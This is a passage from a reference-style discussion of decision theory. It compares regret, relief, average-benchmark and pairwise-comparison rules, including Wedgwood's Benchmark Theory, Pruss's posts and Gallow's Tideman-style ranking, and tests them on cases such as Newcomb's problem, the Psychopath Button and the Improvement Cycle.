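Whichever option you decide on, the rule recommends a different one. This is worse than CDT's instability in Death in Damascus, where neither city is ratifiable, because here red is ratifiable and pays the most. Once you decide on red, the benchmark in each state becomes red's value in that state. The rule then ranks green above red, because green pays $5 more than red in the state that pressing green would reveal.

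With two options, you can work out exactly what the weights do. Let q be the probability that you will choose A, and let D(K) again be the amount by which A beats B in state K. Then

S(A) = (1 − q) × the sum over K of P(K|A) × D(K)

S(B) = −q × the sum over K of P(K|B) × D(K)

S(A) − S(B) = the sum over K of [(1 − q)P(K|A) + qP(K|B)] × D(K)

CDT would give the same difference for someone whose probability of choosing A was 1 − q, so the choice-weighted average ranks two options as CDT would if your probabilities of choosing them were swapped. CDT favours pressing the Psychopath Button when Paul is more than 90% sure that he won't press it, whereas the choice-weighted average favours pressing when he is more than 90% sure that he will. If he is 95% sure that he will, pressing scores −4.5 and not pressing scores −9.5. Few people who dislike CDT's verdict on the Button will prefer this one.

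The weights should be your overall probabilities of choosing each option, rather than your probabilities given the state, P(B|K), because using P(B|K) makes the rule useless when the predictor is perfect. In each state you are then certain to choose the option the predictor foresaw, so the benchmark is the value of that option. Every option is therefore compared with itself and scores 0.

A more general objection to using these probabilities, which Gallow makes against CDT, applies equally to a choice-weighted benchmark. Your initial guess about what you will do may not be connected with what you actually do. If you follow EDT, for example, your choice depends only on the payoffs and the probabilities given each option. If you start out wrongly expecting to choose something else, that expectation is no evidence about the prediction. Under a rule that used it, your choice would be irrational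 because of a fact that had no bearing on how well you would do.

### Measuring from a fixed alternative

A counterfactual benchmark avoids both problems by fixing one alternative, N, and comparing every option with it. If N is doing nothing, an option's score is the difference you expect it to make, which is how people often think about the effects of their actions. The benchmark also doesn't change if another option becomes better, worse or more likely.

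In Newcomb's problem, let N be walking away with neither box. Its value is $0 whether or not the million is there, so b(K) = 0 in both states and each option's score is its EDT value. The rule therefore recommends taking one box, as it did with the earlier benchmark of $500,000 in both states. The result is more troubling here because walking away is a natural baseline, and someone who thinks in terms of the difference their choice makes may well use it.

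The problem with a fixed baseline is that it credits you with the money the predictor left. Compared with walking away, one-boxing gains you a million if the million is there. Two-boxing would have gained you $1,001,000 in that state, but the rule doesn't make that comparison, because it scores two-boxing in the state where the box is empty. The counterfactual benchmark therefore compares options within a state, as Gandalf advises, but its scores still depend on what your choice indicates about which state you are in.

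Relief would give the same result if walking away were one of your options. Walking away would be the worst option, or tied for worst, in both states, so the benchmark would be $0 in each.

You could instead use one of the original two options as the baseline. Measured against two-boxing, two-boxing scores 0 and one-boxing scores −$1,000. Measured against one-boxing, two-boxing scores +$1,000 and one-boxing scores 0. Either way the rule now favours two boxes. But in the Psychopath Button case, the choice of baseline matters:

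| Baseline | Press scores | Don't press scores | The rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not pressing | −90 | 0 | Not pressing |
| Pressing | 0 | −10 | Pressing |

If you count not pressing as "doing nothing" and use it as the benchmark, you get the answer most people want. But the argument for the rule was that only differences between the options within a state matter, and those differences don't determine which option should be the benchmark. You need another reason to treat not pressing as special. Even if there is one, it won't help with Newcomb's problem, where using doing nothing as the benchmark turns the rule back into EDT.

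### Regret in hindsight and regret in foresight

So far, regret has meant how far your choice falls short of the best option in the actual state. You would feel this kind of regret after seeing what was in every box. But you might also regret a choice before you know the outcome, because the choice itself has made another option look better.

The difference appears in a case Gallow calls the Frustrator. You must take one of three boxes, A, B or C. C always holds $40, and a predictor has filled the others to frustrate you:

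| | A predicted | B predicted | C predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $40 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $40 |
| Take C | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Whichever box you take, there is an 80% chance that it was the one predicted and a 10% chance of each of the other predictions.

Regret in hindsight is the expected shortfall from the best option in each state:

regret in hindsight of A = the sum over K of P(K|A) × [the highest V(B,K) of any option − V(A,K)]

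If you take A, you fall $100 short only when A was predicted, so your expected shortfall is 0.8 × $100 = $80. If you take C, you fall $60 short only when A or B was predicted, so your expected shortfall is 0.1 × $60 + 0.1 × $60 = $12.

Regret in foresight is the shortfall from the single alternative with the best expectation, using the probabilities you have after choosing:

regret in foresight of A = [the highest value, for any option B, of the sum over K of P(K|A) × V(B,K)] − [the sum over K of P(K|A) × V(A,K)]

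If you take A, you should expect $14 from it, $84 from B and $40 from C, so A falls short by $84 − $14 = $70. If you take C, you get $40, and A and B would each be worth $42 on average, so C falls short by $2. An option is ratifiable exactly when its regret in foresight is 0, so none of the three boxes is ratifiable.

| | Regret in hindsight | Regret in foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Box A or B | 80 | 70 |
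| Box C | 12 | 2 |

Both kinds of regret favour C, as Gallow does. CDT never favours C, however likely you think each choice is. Gallow's formulas for the CDT values of A and B imply that their average is always at least $42, so at least one of them is worth more than the $40 in C.

The Frustrator is also stronger evidence against relief than the tie in the Button case. Box A has an expected relief of 10, because there is a 10% chance that it holds $100 while B is empty. Box C has an expected relief of 8. Relief therefore ranks A, where you should expect $14, above C, which certainly holds $40. The average, like regret, ranks C above A, scoring A at −32 and C at about −1.3.

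Regret in hindsight is never smaller than regret in foresight. Suppose you could switch to another option after choosing. Regret in foresight is what you would expect to gain by switching on the evidence you have, and regret in hindsight is what you would expect to gain if you learned the state before switching. The gap between them is the value of learning the state. In the Frustrator the gap is 10 for every box, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but it can when one choice leaves you much less certain about the state than another.

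In an example devised for this reference, you can take $50 or open one of two boxes, Left and Right. If a perfect predictor expected you to take the $50, it put $90 in a box chosen by coin toss and left the other empty. If it expected you to open a particular box, it put $40 in that box and nothing in the other.

| | You receive | Regret in hindsight | Regret in foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the $50 | $50 | 40 | 0 |
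| Open Left or Right | $40 | 10 | 10 |

If you take the $50, one of the boxes holds $90, so you will always wish afterwards that you had opened it. But you couldn't have known which one, and a box picked at random would be worth only $45. Regret in hindsight includes the full $40 difference, so it favours opening a box, even though you then receive $40 and can be certain that the $50 was better. Regret in foresight favours the $50. Using the average as the benchmark leads to the same mistake as hindsight, since taking the $50 scores about 3.3 and opening either box scores 10.

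Foresight seems to be the better measure of a mistake, because it compares your choice only with what you could have decided to do on the evidence that choice gives you. But it does not fit the formula for expected surplus, because the comparison depends on which option you are assessing. If you take A in the Frustrator, you compare it with B in every state, and if you take B, you compare it with A.

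Foresight doesn't help in Three Shells either. Each choice there reveals the state exactly, so the two kinds of regret are equal and both favour the sure dollar.

### Pruss's attempt to find a rule

In August 2025, Pruss wrote three blog posts that take a different approach to regret in foresight. The first, *An odd decision theory* (Pruss 2025), is about choosing between two unfamiliar flavours of ice cream, A and B. A gene makes people likely to choose A and will also cause them to die horribly. People with the gene enjoy A and dislike B, and people without it have the opposite tastes. You have a 75% chance of having the gene. CDT favours A, because you will probably like it. EDT favours B, because choosing B is a sign that you don't have the gene.

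Pruss thinks either flavour is fine. If you choose A, you will take this as evidence that you have the gene and so will enjoy A. If you choose B, you will similarly expect to enjoy B. He proposes that an option is permissible if CDT permits it once you update your beliefs on having chosen it. This restates the ratifiability test. It permits both flavours and recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Pruss admits that it sometimes permits no option, which he finds weird.

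The next day, in *An immediate regret principle*, Pruss (2025) examined a reason for accepting such a test, the principle that a decision is irrational if learning that you have made it immediately makes it rational to regret it. In his example, a predictor has put $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expected you not to take. Whichever you take, you will think the other is more likely to hold the money. The predictor only needs to be right more than half the time, as a friend might be.

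Pruss was inclined to see this as a counterexample to the principle, and tried weakening it to say that you can't be required to regret a decision you know you made *rationally*. Taking either box could then be neither rational nor irrational. However, the weaker principle no longer shows that you should take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, only that taking one isn't rational.

The fee case comes from the third post. Both boxes pass the test there, even though one of them costs $10 more, so the test can't explain why you should take the free one. Pruss therefore turned it into a score for two options. You update on having chosen an option and work out how much better it then looks than the alternative:

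d(A) = the sum over K of P(K|A) × [V(A,K) − V(B,K)]

You then choose the option with the higher score. The score is twice the expected surplus with the midpoint benchmark, so both always rank the options the same way. Pruss puts the scores in the fee case at about $90 for A and $100 for B. B's score is $110 if you include the fee you avoid, but B scores higher either way. He later noticed that the philosopher David Barnett had already proposed an equivalent score, called graded ratifiability.

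Pruss called his score gerrymandered and said he didn't know how to extend it to more than two options. There are two obvious ways to try, and his own example from the comments shows how they differ. It has three boxes:

| | A predicted | B predicted | C predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $100 | $150 | $0 |
| Take B | $140 | $90 | $0 |
| Take C | $0 | $0 | $1 |

A commenter suggested choosing the best of the ratifiable options. Pruss replied that C is the only ratifiable option here and is clearly the wrong choice.

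If you extend the score by comparing each option with its best alternative, then with a perfect predictor A scores 100 − 140 = −40, B scores 90 − 150 = −60, and C scores +1. The rule favours C, which Pruss had just ruled out. If you instead compare each option with the average of its alternatives, A scores 100 − 70 = 30, B scores 90 − 75 = 15, and C still scores +1, so the rule favours A.

Comparing an option with the average of its alternatives gives the same ranking as the plain average benchmark because, with n options, the surplus over the plain average is (n − 1)/n times the surplus over the average of the others. So this extension gives a sensible answer for Pruss's boxes but still recommends pressing neither button in the case with the twin. Barnett keeps the two-option score and applies it to each pair of options separately, which can produce circular preferences. Pruss remained dissatisfied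 with the proposal and wondered whether there is any good general way to choose when you have evidence about what your own choice will be.

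## Deciding which options set the benchmark

When a benchmark averages all the options, the verdict can depend on options nobody would take. In Newcomb's problem, for example, you could walk away with neither box. By this report's own arithmetic, adding that to the list changes the verdict from two boxes to one:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
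| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take neither box | $0 | $0 |
| Plain average | $667,000 | $333 |

One-boxing now scores 333,000 and two-boxing about 667. With only the two original options, they scored −500 and +500.

The million no longer cancels out, because someone who takes neither box doesn't get it. It raises the average by only two-thirds of a million. The remaining third counts in favour of one-boxing, even though the benchmark was supposed to remove this kind of good news.

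You can't avoid the problem by saying that walking away is an unusual option. Wedgwood points out that every decision includes dreadful options. You could commit a serious crime in a way that is certain to get you arrested, or give all your money to the politician you most despise. He thinks that merely being able to do these things shouldn't affect what it is rational to choose.

### The Left and Right boxes

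Wedgwood illustrates the problem with two boxes, Left and Right. You must take one, and a predictor has filled them according to which one it expected you to take:

| | Left predicted | Right predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $100 | $1,000 |
| Take Right | $120 | $500 |
| Midpoint | $110 | $750 |

If the predictor is certain to be right, taking Left gets you $100, which is $10 below the midpoint, and taking Right gets you $500, which is $250 below it. So the midpoint rule favours Left by $240, but EDT favours Right because $500 is more than $100.

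Wedgwood finds Left acceptable because it gets you only $20 less than you could have had, whereas Right gets you $500 less. He reports that many philosophers he asked disagree. But whichever box you prefer, it would be strange to change your mind because you remembered that you could also do something terrible.

This happens when the benchmark is the plain average. Wedgwood supposes there are enough terrible options to bring the benchmark down to about −$100,000 in both states. Left then scores 100,099 and Right 100,500, so Right wins.

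In fact two extra options are enough. Suppose they have the same value as each other, and that this value is the same in both states. If n is the total number of options, Left's lead over Right is

S(Left) − S(Right) = 1,280/n − 400

| Options added | Left's lead over Right |
|---|---|
| None | 240 |
| One | 27 |
| Two | −80 |
| Ten | −293 |

The value of the added options doesn't appear in the formula, because it changes both scores by the same amount. Two added options reverse the verdict whether each is worth −$1, −$1,000,000 or +$1,000,000. The verdict reverses because the benchmark varies less between the two states, whether it is low or high. As you add more of these options, the benchmark becomes nearly the same in both states, and a benchmark that is the same in every state gives EDT's ranking. Right's lead therefore approaches $400, its lead under EDT.

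An added option can also distort the benchmark by being much worse in one state than in another. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* adds a third option to the Psychopath Button, worth −210 if Paul is a psychopath and −10 if he isn't. The average value of the three options is then −100 if he is a psychopath and 0 if he isn't. Pressing scores −90 + 100 = +10 and not pressing scores 0, so under the rule Paul should press. Pressing is still almost certain to kill him, but it scores higher because the third option lowers the average in the state where he is a psychopath.

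Additions like these don't affect regret, because an option that is worse than some other option in every state never sets the benchmark for regret. Left still has a regret of 20 and Right a regret of 500, however many terrible options you list. Relief is more vulnerable than the average, because a single option with the same very low value in both states becomes the benchmark in both and turns relief into EDT.

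### Leaving out dominated options

Wedgwood suggests calculating the average only from options that deserve to be taken seriously. One of his tests is dominance, by which he leaves out any option that is worse than some other single option in at least one state and better than it in none.

This test removes the third option in the Button case, which restores the verdict against pressing. In Newcomb's problem it removes walking away, but it also removes one-boxing, because two-boxing is better in both states. Two-boxing then wins because it is the only option left, and the benchmark plays no part. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* notes that Wedgwood ignores his own test when he discusses Newcomb's problem. It also objects that many philosophers accept one-boxing, so a decision theory should show that dominated options are irrational instead of assuming it.

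Wedgwood denies that the exclusion is ad hoc. He argues that a dominated option loses a two-way comparison with the option that dominates it, wherever the benchmark lies and whatever the probabilities, as long as none is zero. Like his similar claim about two-option choices, this holds when the benchmark lies between the two values. But a dominated option can still rank first when the benchmark is the average of three or more options.

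*Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* shows this with different payoffs in the case of the duplicate twin and the red and green buttons:

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Press green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Press neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Plain average | $40 | $30 | $100 |

Pressing red scores 5 − 40 = −35, pressing green scores 0 − 30 = −30, and pressing neither scores 60 − 100 = −40. The rule therefore ranks green first, even though pressing neither gets you $60 for certain and pressing green always gets you less. Wedgwood's exclusion would remove green. The objection is that the rule's scores give no reason to exclude green, since they rank it first.

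Removing green doesn't give a good result either. With only red and neither left, the benchmark is $32.50 if your twin presses red and $130 if your twin presses neither. Red scores −27.5 and neither scores −70, so the rule selects red, from which you should expect to get $5.

Wedgwood could defend pressing red in the same way as choosing Left. If you press red, you miss out on $55, but if you press neither, you miss out on $140, because red would have paid $200 instead of $60. This defense is harder to accept here because you are giving up a guaranteed $60 for an almost certain $5.

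Critics also object to leaving out options that are only *weakly* dominated, meaning that they tie with the better option in some states. This can conflict with game theory, as an example devised for this reference shows. You and another player each choose Up or Down, and the payoffs are the same for both of you:

| | Other player chooses Up | Other player chooses Down |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Up | $10 | $0 |
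| You choose Down | $10 | $1 |

If you both choose Up, you each get $10 and neither of you could do better by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But Up is weakly dominated by Down, so Wedgwood's test removes it. If you both apply the test, you both choose Down and get $1.

Up is just as good as Down if you are certain that the other player will choose Up, though a defender of the test can say that Down is better if there is any chance that they will choose Down. Wedgwood's argument covers only cases where no probability is zero, so it gives no reason to exclude Up when you are certain. The case for leaving out options that are worse in every state is much stronger.

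### Leaving out options you won't choose

Wedgwood's other test leaves out any option you are virtually certain you will never choose. Most people would never seriously consider giving all their money to a politician they despise, so the test removes many terrible options without appealing to dominance.

*Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* replies that we can suppose Paul isn't sure he will avoid the third option. Wedgwood also can't assume that people are always certain they won't choose irrationally. If they were, they would already know which options were irrational and wouldn't need a decision theory.

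The test can also remove the wrong option. Suppose Paul is virtually certain that he will press the button. Then he is virtually certain that he won't refrain, so the test removes refraining and leaves pressing as his only serious option, even though pressing is a mistake.

Wedgwood could restrict the test to options you are sure to reject because they are bad. But he would then need to say what makes an option bad enough to ignore, without relying on the scores the test is supposed to correct.

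### A foolish option that passes both tests

A foolish option is undominated if it is best in even one very unlikely state, a point *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* credits to Briggs. It still seems that adding such an option shouldn't change how the others rank.

The same thing can happen without an unlikely state. Add an option X to Wedgwood's boxes, in an example devised for this reference:

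| | Left predicted | Right predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $100 | $1,000 |
| Take Right | $120 | $500 |
| Take X | $2,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Suppose that taking X tells you nothing about the prediction, so that each state is equally likely if you take it. On average you should expect to lose $499,000, so you'd be foolish to take it. But X is the best option if Left was predicted, so nothing dominates it. Suppose too that you aren't quite certain you won't take it. X then passes both of Wedgwood's tests, and it reverses the choice between Left and Right:

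| Benchmark | Left scores | Right scores | X scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best value, without X | −20 | −500 | |
| Best value, with X | −1,900 | −500 | −500,500 |
| Plain average, without X | −10 | −250 | |
| Plain average, with X | −640 | 333,333 | −332,953 |

Left falls behind when the benchmark is the best value, because X would have paid $2,000 in the state that taking Left reveals. Right moves ahead when the benchmark is the average, mainly because X is so bad in the state that taking Right reveals. X ranks last under both benchmarks.

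There is no good justification for this result when the benchmark is the average. The fact that you could have lost a million dollars by doing something else doesn't make Right a better choice. Regret is easier to defend, because someone who takes Left can be certain that X would have paid $1,900 more. A defender could say that this is a real cost of taking Left that didn't exist before.

The natural answer is that you could never have counted on getting the $2,000. If you decide to take X, you are no longer certain that Left was predicted, and you have an even chance of losing a million dollars. But this answer also threatens the original argument against Right. Right has a regret of 500 because Left would have held $1,000, and you can't count on getting that $1,000 either, because if you decide to take Left, you find $100.

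Someone who wants to ignore X but still prefer Left to Right has to explain why the $1,000 counts and the $2,000 doesn't. The obvious explanation, that Left is a sensible option and X isn't, is circular because the rule was supposed to determine which options are sensible.

A related criticism of Wedgwood is that he relies on a principle he also rejects, that an extra option shouldn't change how the others rank. He uses something like it when he complains about terrible options, but he doesn't accept it in general. He thinks a choice between two options is a different situation from a choice among three, so there is no reason to expect the ranking to stay the same.

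Wedgwood answers that sane options may affect the ranking and insane ones may not. This is consistent, and *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* agrees that extra options can sometimes matter. It objects only that the rule lets them matter in some cases where they clearly shouldn't. Wedgwood's answer therefore depends on distinguishing sane options from insane ones, and X is sane by his two tests.

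### Repeating the elimination

Wedgwood also offers a more complicated procedure, which doesn't commit him to one benchmark at the start:

1. Leave out dominated options and options you are virtually certain not to choose.
2. Take every possible group of the remaining options, from a single option to the whole list. The average value of each group is an admissible benchmark.
3. Score the options using each admissible benchmark, and drop any option that never comes out best.
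4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the options that are left until you can't drop any more. All the options that remain are rational.

This procedure drops X in the first round because X isn't best on any admissible benchmark. But Left and Right are each best on at least one. If Left alone sets the benchmark, Left scores 0 and Right −500, and if Right alone sets it, Left scores −20 and Right 0. The procedure therefore permits both and no longer gives the original verdict for Left.

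The same thing happens with the Psychopath Button. If pressing alone sets the benchmark, pressing scores 0 and not pressing scores −10. Pressing therefore counts as rational under the procedure, which is the result Wedgwood designed his theory to avoid.

He could fix this by requiring each group to contain at least two options. With two options left, the only benchmark would then be their midpoint, which favours Left and not pressing. This version also drops X in the first round, so it gives the original verdict in both cases.

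But the repaired version fails in yet another case with the twin, also from *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*:

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Press green | $0 | $10 | −$40 |
| Press neither | $5 | $5 | $0 |

If your twin does the same as you, pressing either button gets you $10 and pressing neither gets you nothing. No option is dominated. As in the first case with the twin, the −$40 for green makes the plain average favour pressing neither.

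Here is what the repaired procedure does in its first round:

| Options that set the benchmark | Red scores | Green scores | Neither scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Red and neither | 2.5 | 7.5 | −5 |
| Green and neither | 7.5 | 2.5 | 20 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Red is never best, so the procedure drops it. The option "neither" then beats green by 20 to 2.5, so the procedure selects the only option from which you should expect to receive nothing.

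Wedgwood's description may allow different groups to set the benchmark in different states. If so, each of the three options is best on some benchmark and the procedure drops none of them. This result is less bad, but it still permits you to press neither button and get $0 when either one would have got you $10.

### Copies of the same option

An extra option can cause problems even if it isn't a bad one. Gallow calls one option a clone of another if it has the same value in every state and choosing it gives you the same evidence about the states. He thinks any reasonable theory should be unaffected by clones, because having two roads to the same city shouldn't change which city you prefer.

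The plain average fails this test. Suppose there is one Left box and m identical Right boxes, with the same amount in each Right box. If Right was predicted, for instance, each Right box holds $500 and Left holds $1,000. The scores are

S(Left) = −20m/(m + 1)

S(Right) = −500/(m + 1)

| Number of Right boxes | Left scores | Each Right box scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −250 |
| 10 | −18.2 | −45.5 |
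| 25 | −19.2 | −19.2 |
| 26 | −19.3 | −18.5 |

With more than 25 Right boxes, the rule favours Right, even though nothing about Right has improved. Right boxes now make up most of the list, so the benchmark is closer to Right's value and Right's score is closer to zero.

This helps Right because its score was negative. When an option's score is positive, copying it makes it look worse. In the case where a fairy godmother has left you cake in Aleppo or Damascus, Damascus scores +4 and Aleppo +1 if there is one road to each. If there are more than four identical roads to Damascus, the plain average favours Aleppo, so you would choose a 60% chance of cake over a 90% chance because of the extra roads to Damascus.

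Gallow uses the same case to criticise CDT. If you start out thinking you are equally likely to take any road, CDT favours Damascus when there is one road to each city. But with five roads to Aleppo and one to Damascus, you start out more than 80% sure you will go to Aleppo, and CDT wrongly favours Aleppo. The average gives the wrong answer when the extra roads lead to Damascus instead.

Regret and relief pass the test, because adding a copy of an option doesn't change the best or worst value in any state. Gallow's own rule, which compares options in pairs, also passes.

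Wedgwood's exclusions don't remove clones, since an exact copy neither dominates the original nor is dominated by it. Counting identical options as one would deal with exact copies but not near-copies. For example, there could be 26 Right boxes, each of which holds an extra cent in a different, extremely unlikely state. No two are identical and none is dominated, but they affect the average almost exactly as identical boxes would.

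### Weighting the options

The choice-weighted average seems better suited to clones, because it counts each option in proportion to how likely you are to choose it. For the Left and Right boxes, only your total probability of taking some Right box matters. If that probability is r, then

S(Left) = −20r

S(Right) = −500(1 − r)

The rule favours Left unless r is above 25/26, or about 96%. If you start out 50% likely to take Right, and adding 25 more Right boxes only divides that 50% among all the Right boxes, the benchmark and the verdict stay the same.

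But the copies may not divide the probability this way. If you think you are equally likely to take any box on the list, the weighted average equals the plain average, and having more than 25 Right boxes still reverses the choice.

In defence of CDT, Gallow also considers the possibility that a true clone must be as likely to be chosen as the original was before. This is a problem for the weighted benchmark too. Suppose you are 51% likely to take Left and 49% likely to take Right. If you add a second Right box and each Right box has a probability of 49%, Left falls to 2%. The total for Right is then 98%, so adding a single copy reverses the verdict.

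Weighting also helps less with bad options than it first appears. The table shows how likely you must be to take the added option before it reverses the choice between the original two. For the Left and Right boxes, it assumes you are equally likely to take either one if you don't take the added option.

| Added option | Reverses the verdict if its probability is above |
|---|---|
| Options with the same value in both states, added to Left and Right | 37.5% in total |
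| Taking neither box in Newcomb's problem | 0.1% |
| X, added to Left and Right | 0.024% |

Weighting works well for options with the same value in both states, because nobody is 37.5% likely to do something terrible for no reason. But in Newcomb's problem, the rule recommends one-boxing if you are even slightly more than 0.1% likely to walk away. Two-boxing is only $1,000 better, and each 0.1% chance of walking away removes $1,000 of the million from the benchmark.

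A chance of about one in 4,200 that you will take X is enough to make the rule switch from Left to Right. If X would cost you a billion dollars instead of a million when Right was predicted, a chance about a thousand times smaller would be enough. So unless you are completely certain that you won't take X, a large enough loss from taking it can always make the rule switch.

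## Comparing options in pairs and resolving cycles

If all the options share a benchmark, a third option can change how two others compare. You can avoid this by comparing the options two at a time, with no shared benchmark. The comparison between Left and Right then doesn't depend on how many copies of Right there are, or on whether you could also do something that would lose you a million dollars. But the results of these comparisons don't always form a ranking.

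### Scoring a pair

Gallow starts from how much you expect one option to improve on another. If you average the amount by which A beats B using your current probabilities, P(K), you get A's CDT value minus B's, which only restates CDT. He therefore switches to the probabilities you would have if you chose A, which gives the same score that Pruss later arrived at:

I(A,B) = the sum over K of P(K|A) × [V(A,K) − V(B,K)]

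I(A,B) is the improvement you should expect A to make on B if you choose A, and I(B,A) is the improvement you should expect B to make on A if you choose B. They use different probabilities, so both can be negative. In Death in Damascus, going to Aleppo has an improvement of −2 and going to Damascus has one of −8. The net comparison is the difference between them:

N(A,B) = I(A,B) − I(B,A)

If N(A,B) is positive, you have a reason to prefer A to B, and the larger the number, the stronger the reason. N(Aleppo,Damascus) is −2 + 8 = 6, so you have a reason to prefer Aleppo.

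With two options, this is the midpoint rule again, because

N(A,B) = 2 × [S(A) − S(B)]

The midpoint rule agrees with CDT at even odds, but treating every option as equally likely and applying CDT does not always work for longer lists. Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* gives a counterexample to an equivalent rule called Sum Theory. Death is again waiting in Aleppo or Damascus and almost always predicts correctly, but your family lives in Aleppo. Staying there is worth 100 if you die and 1,100 if you live, and going to Damascus is worth 0 if you die and 1,000 if you live. At even odds, Aleppo averages 600 and Damascus 500.

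A third option is to go to Babylon, where Death's brother will torture and kill you. This is worth −500 whatever Death predicted. If Death predicted Babylon, he will be in Aleppo. With three equally likely options, Aleppo averages 433 and Damascus 667, so adding Babylon changes the rule's recommendation to Damascus. N(Aleppo,Damascus) is 200 with or without Babylon.

According to Gallow, Barnett's theory of graded ratifiability is that you should prefer A to B exactly when the pairwise comparison N(A,B) is above zero, and be indifferent between them when it is zero, whatever other options you have.

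Adopting N commits you to the midpoint rule's verdicts on two options, some of which are hard to accept. Podgorski describes a choice between two boxes, A and B. If the predictor expected you to take A, it put $10,000 in A. If it expected you to take B, it put $1,000 in B and paid a million dollars into your bank account yesterday. With a near-perfect predictor, taking A gets you $10,000 more than B would have, while taking B gets you only $1,000 more than A would have, so N favours A. But people who take B end up with $1,001,000, compared with $10,000 for people who take A.

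Podgorski defends taking A, because the only reason to insist on B seems to be that it brings good news about something outside your control. He also mentions a variant that permits either box, since both are ratifiable, and uses N only when neither option is. A drawback is that this variant would let you pay a pointless $10 fee in Pruss's fee case, where both boxes are ratifiable but one comes with the fee.

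### A circle of preferences

Gallow's Improvement Cycle shows what can go wrong with three options. You must take one of three boxes, P, Q or R. A predictor has put money in one of them:

| | Predictor expected P | Predictor expected Q | Predictor expected R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take P | $0 | $150 | $0 |
| Take Q | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Take R | $50 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box you take, there is an 80% chance that the predictor expected it and a 10% chance for each of the others. To compare the boxes, first work out what each would be worth on average, given the evidence you would have after choosing:

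| If you take | P is worth | Q is worth | R is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $15 | $10 | $40 |
| Q | $120 | $10 | $5 |
| R | $15 | $80 | $5 |

If you take P, for example, there is an 80% chance that R holds $50, so R is worth $40. The comparisons follow from the table:

- P against Q: I(P,Q) = 15 − 10 = 5 and I(Q,P) = 10 − 120 = −110, so N(P,Q) = 115.
- Q against R: I(Q,R) = 10 − 5 = 5 and I(R,Q) = 5 − 80 = −75, so N(Q,R) = 80.
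- R against P: I(R,P) = 5 − 15 = −10 and I(P,R) = 15 − 40 = −25, so N(R,P) = 15.

P looks better than Q whichever of the two you take, and Q likewise looks better than R, so both pairs resemble Newcomb's problem. R and P are more like Death in Damascus, because each looks worse than the other once you take it, though R looks worse by a smaller amount.

Under Barnett's rule you prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, so whichever box you consider taking, there is another that you prefer. Gallow reports that Barnett recognises that such cycles can occur. Podgorski says that, because of the trouble with three or more options, Barnett doesn't turn his rule into an account of what you ought to do.

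Gallow thinks circular preferences are irrational. If you prefer P to Q and Q to R, you should prefer P to R. If you also prefer R to P, it follows that you should prefer P to itself. He even suspects that nobody can have circular preferences. To prefer Q to R and P to Q, you must be steadily willing to trade R for Q and then Q for P. If you know that the two trades together swap R for P, you can't also be steadily willing to trade P for R.

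You could accept that the preferences are irrational and still think all three comparisons are correct. Gallow keeps the comparisons but treats each one as a reason that stronger reasons can override.

### Accepting the strongest comparisons first

Gallow turns the comparisons into a ranking as follows:

1. Work out N for every pair of options. Write down a preference for the winner, or indifference if N is zero.
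2. Put the results in order, from the largest N to the smallest.
3. Go down the list and accept each result, unless it would complete a circle with results you have already accepted. In that case, strike it out.
4. Fill in what follows from the results you have accepted. For instance, if you prefer A to B and are indifferent between B and C, then you prefer A to C.

In the Improvement Cycle, you accept P over Q at 115 and Q over R at 80. You then reject R over P at 15 because it would complete the cycle. The ranking is P, Q, R, so you take P.

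The method comes from elections, where majority preferences can form a cycle even if every voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose three voters rank three candidates. The first ranks them Adams, Brown, Clark; the second Brown, Clark, Adams; and the third Clark, Adams, Brown. Two voters prefer Adams to Brown, two prefer Brown to Clark, and two prefer Clark to Adams. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman published a voting method that resolves such cycles by accepting the largest majorities first and discarding any that conflict with them. Gallow says his theory is formally identical to Tideman's method, with N(A,B) in place of the size of A's majority over B.

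The expected surplus rule gives a different ranking of the boxes. The scores for regret, the plain average and EDT are this reference's own arithmetic:

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallow's procedure | P | Q | R |
| Regret | P (−50) | R (−95) | Q (−125) |
| Plain average | P (−6.7) | R (−28.3) | Q (−35) |
| EDT | P (15) | Q (10) | R (5) |

All four rules choose P, but the two benchmark rules put R above Q. Q scores badly on those two because if you take it, P probably holds $150, which raises the benchmark. That is a good reason to prefer P to Q but has little to do with whether Q is better than R. You should expect Q to be worth $5 more than R if you take Q, and $75 more if you take R. Someone who ranks R above Q because of the money in P is measuring how big a mistake each choice would be. Gallow's order seems a better guide to which of the two boxes to prefer.

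But his procedure can be very sensitive to small changes in the payoffs. Suppose R holds x dollars instead of $50 when the predictor expected P. By this reference's arithmetic, N(R,P) is 0.9x − 30, N(Q,R) is 90 − 0.2x, and N(P,Q) stays at 115. If x is 109, R over P is still the weakest result, and the ranking is P, Q, R. If x is 110, Q over R becomes the weakest, and the ranking is R, P, Q.

An extra dollar therefore moves R from last place to first. Under regret, R also overtakes P as x rises past $106.25, but R is already second by then, and the two scores are equal at that point. A defender of the procedure can reply that every ranking of a cycle has to break it somewhere, and that a small change can always alter which break is best. This reply is fair for the choice between P and R, but less convincing for Q, which drops from second to third even though its comparison with R has hardly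 changed.

### Ties

When two comparisons are equally strong, you could put either one first, and this can decide the outcome. In Gallow's Symmetric Improvement Cycle, everything is as before except that each of the three prizes is $100. Then N(P,Q), N(Q,R) and N(R,P) are all 70. There are six ways to order these three results. In each, you accept the first two and strike out the third, which leaves one of three rankings:

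- P, Q, R
- Q, R, P
- R, P, Q

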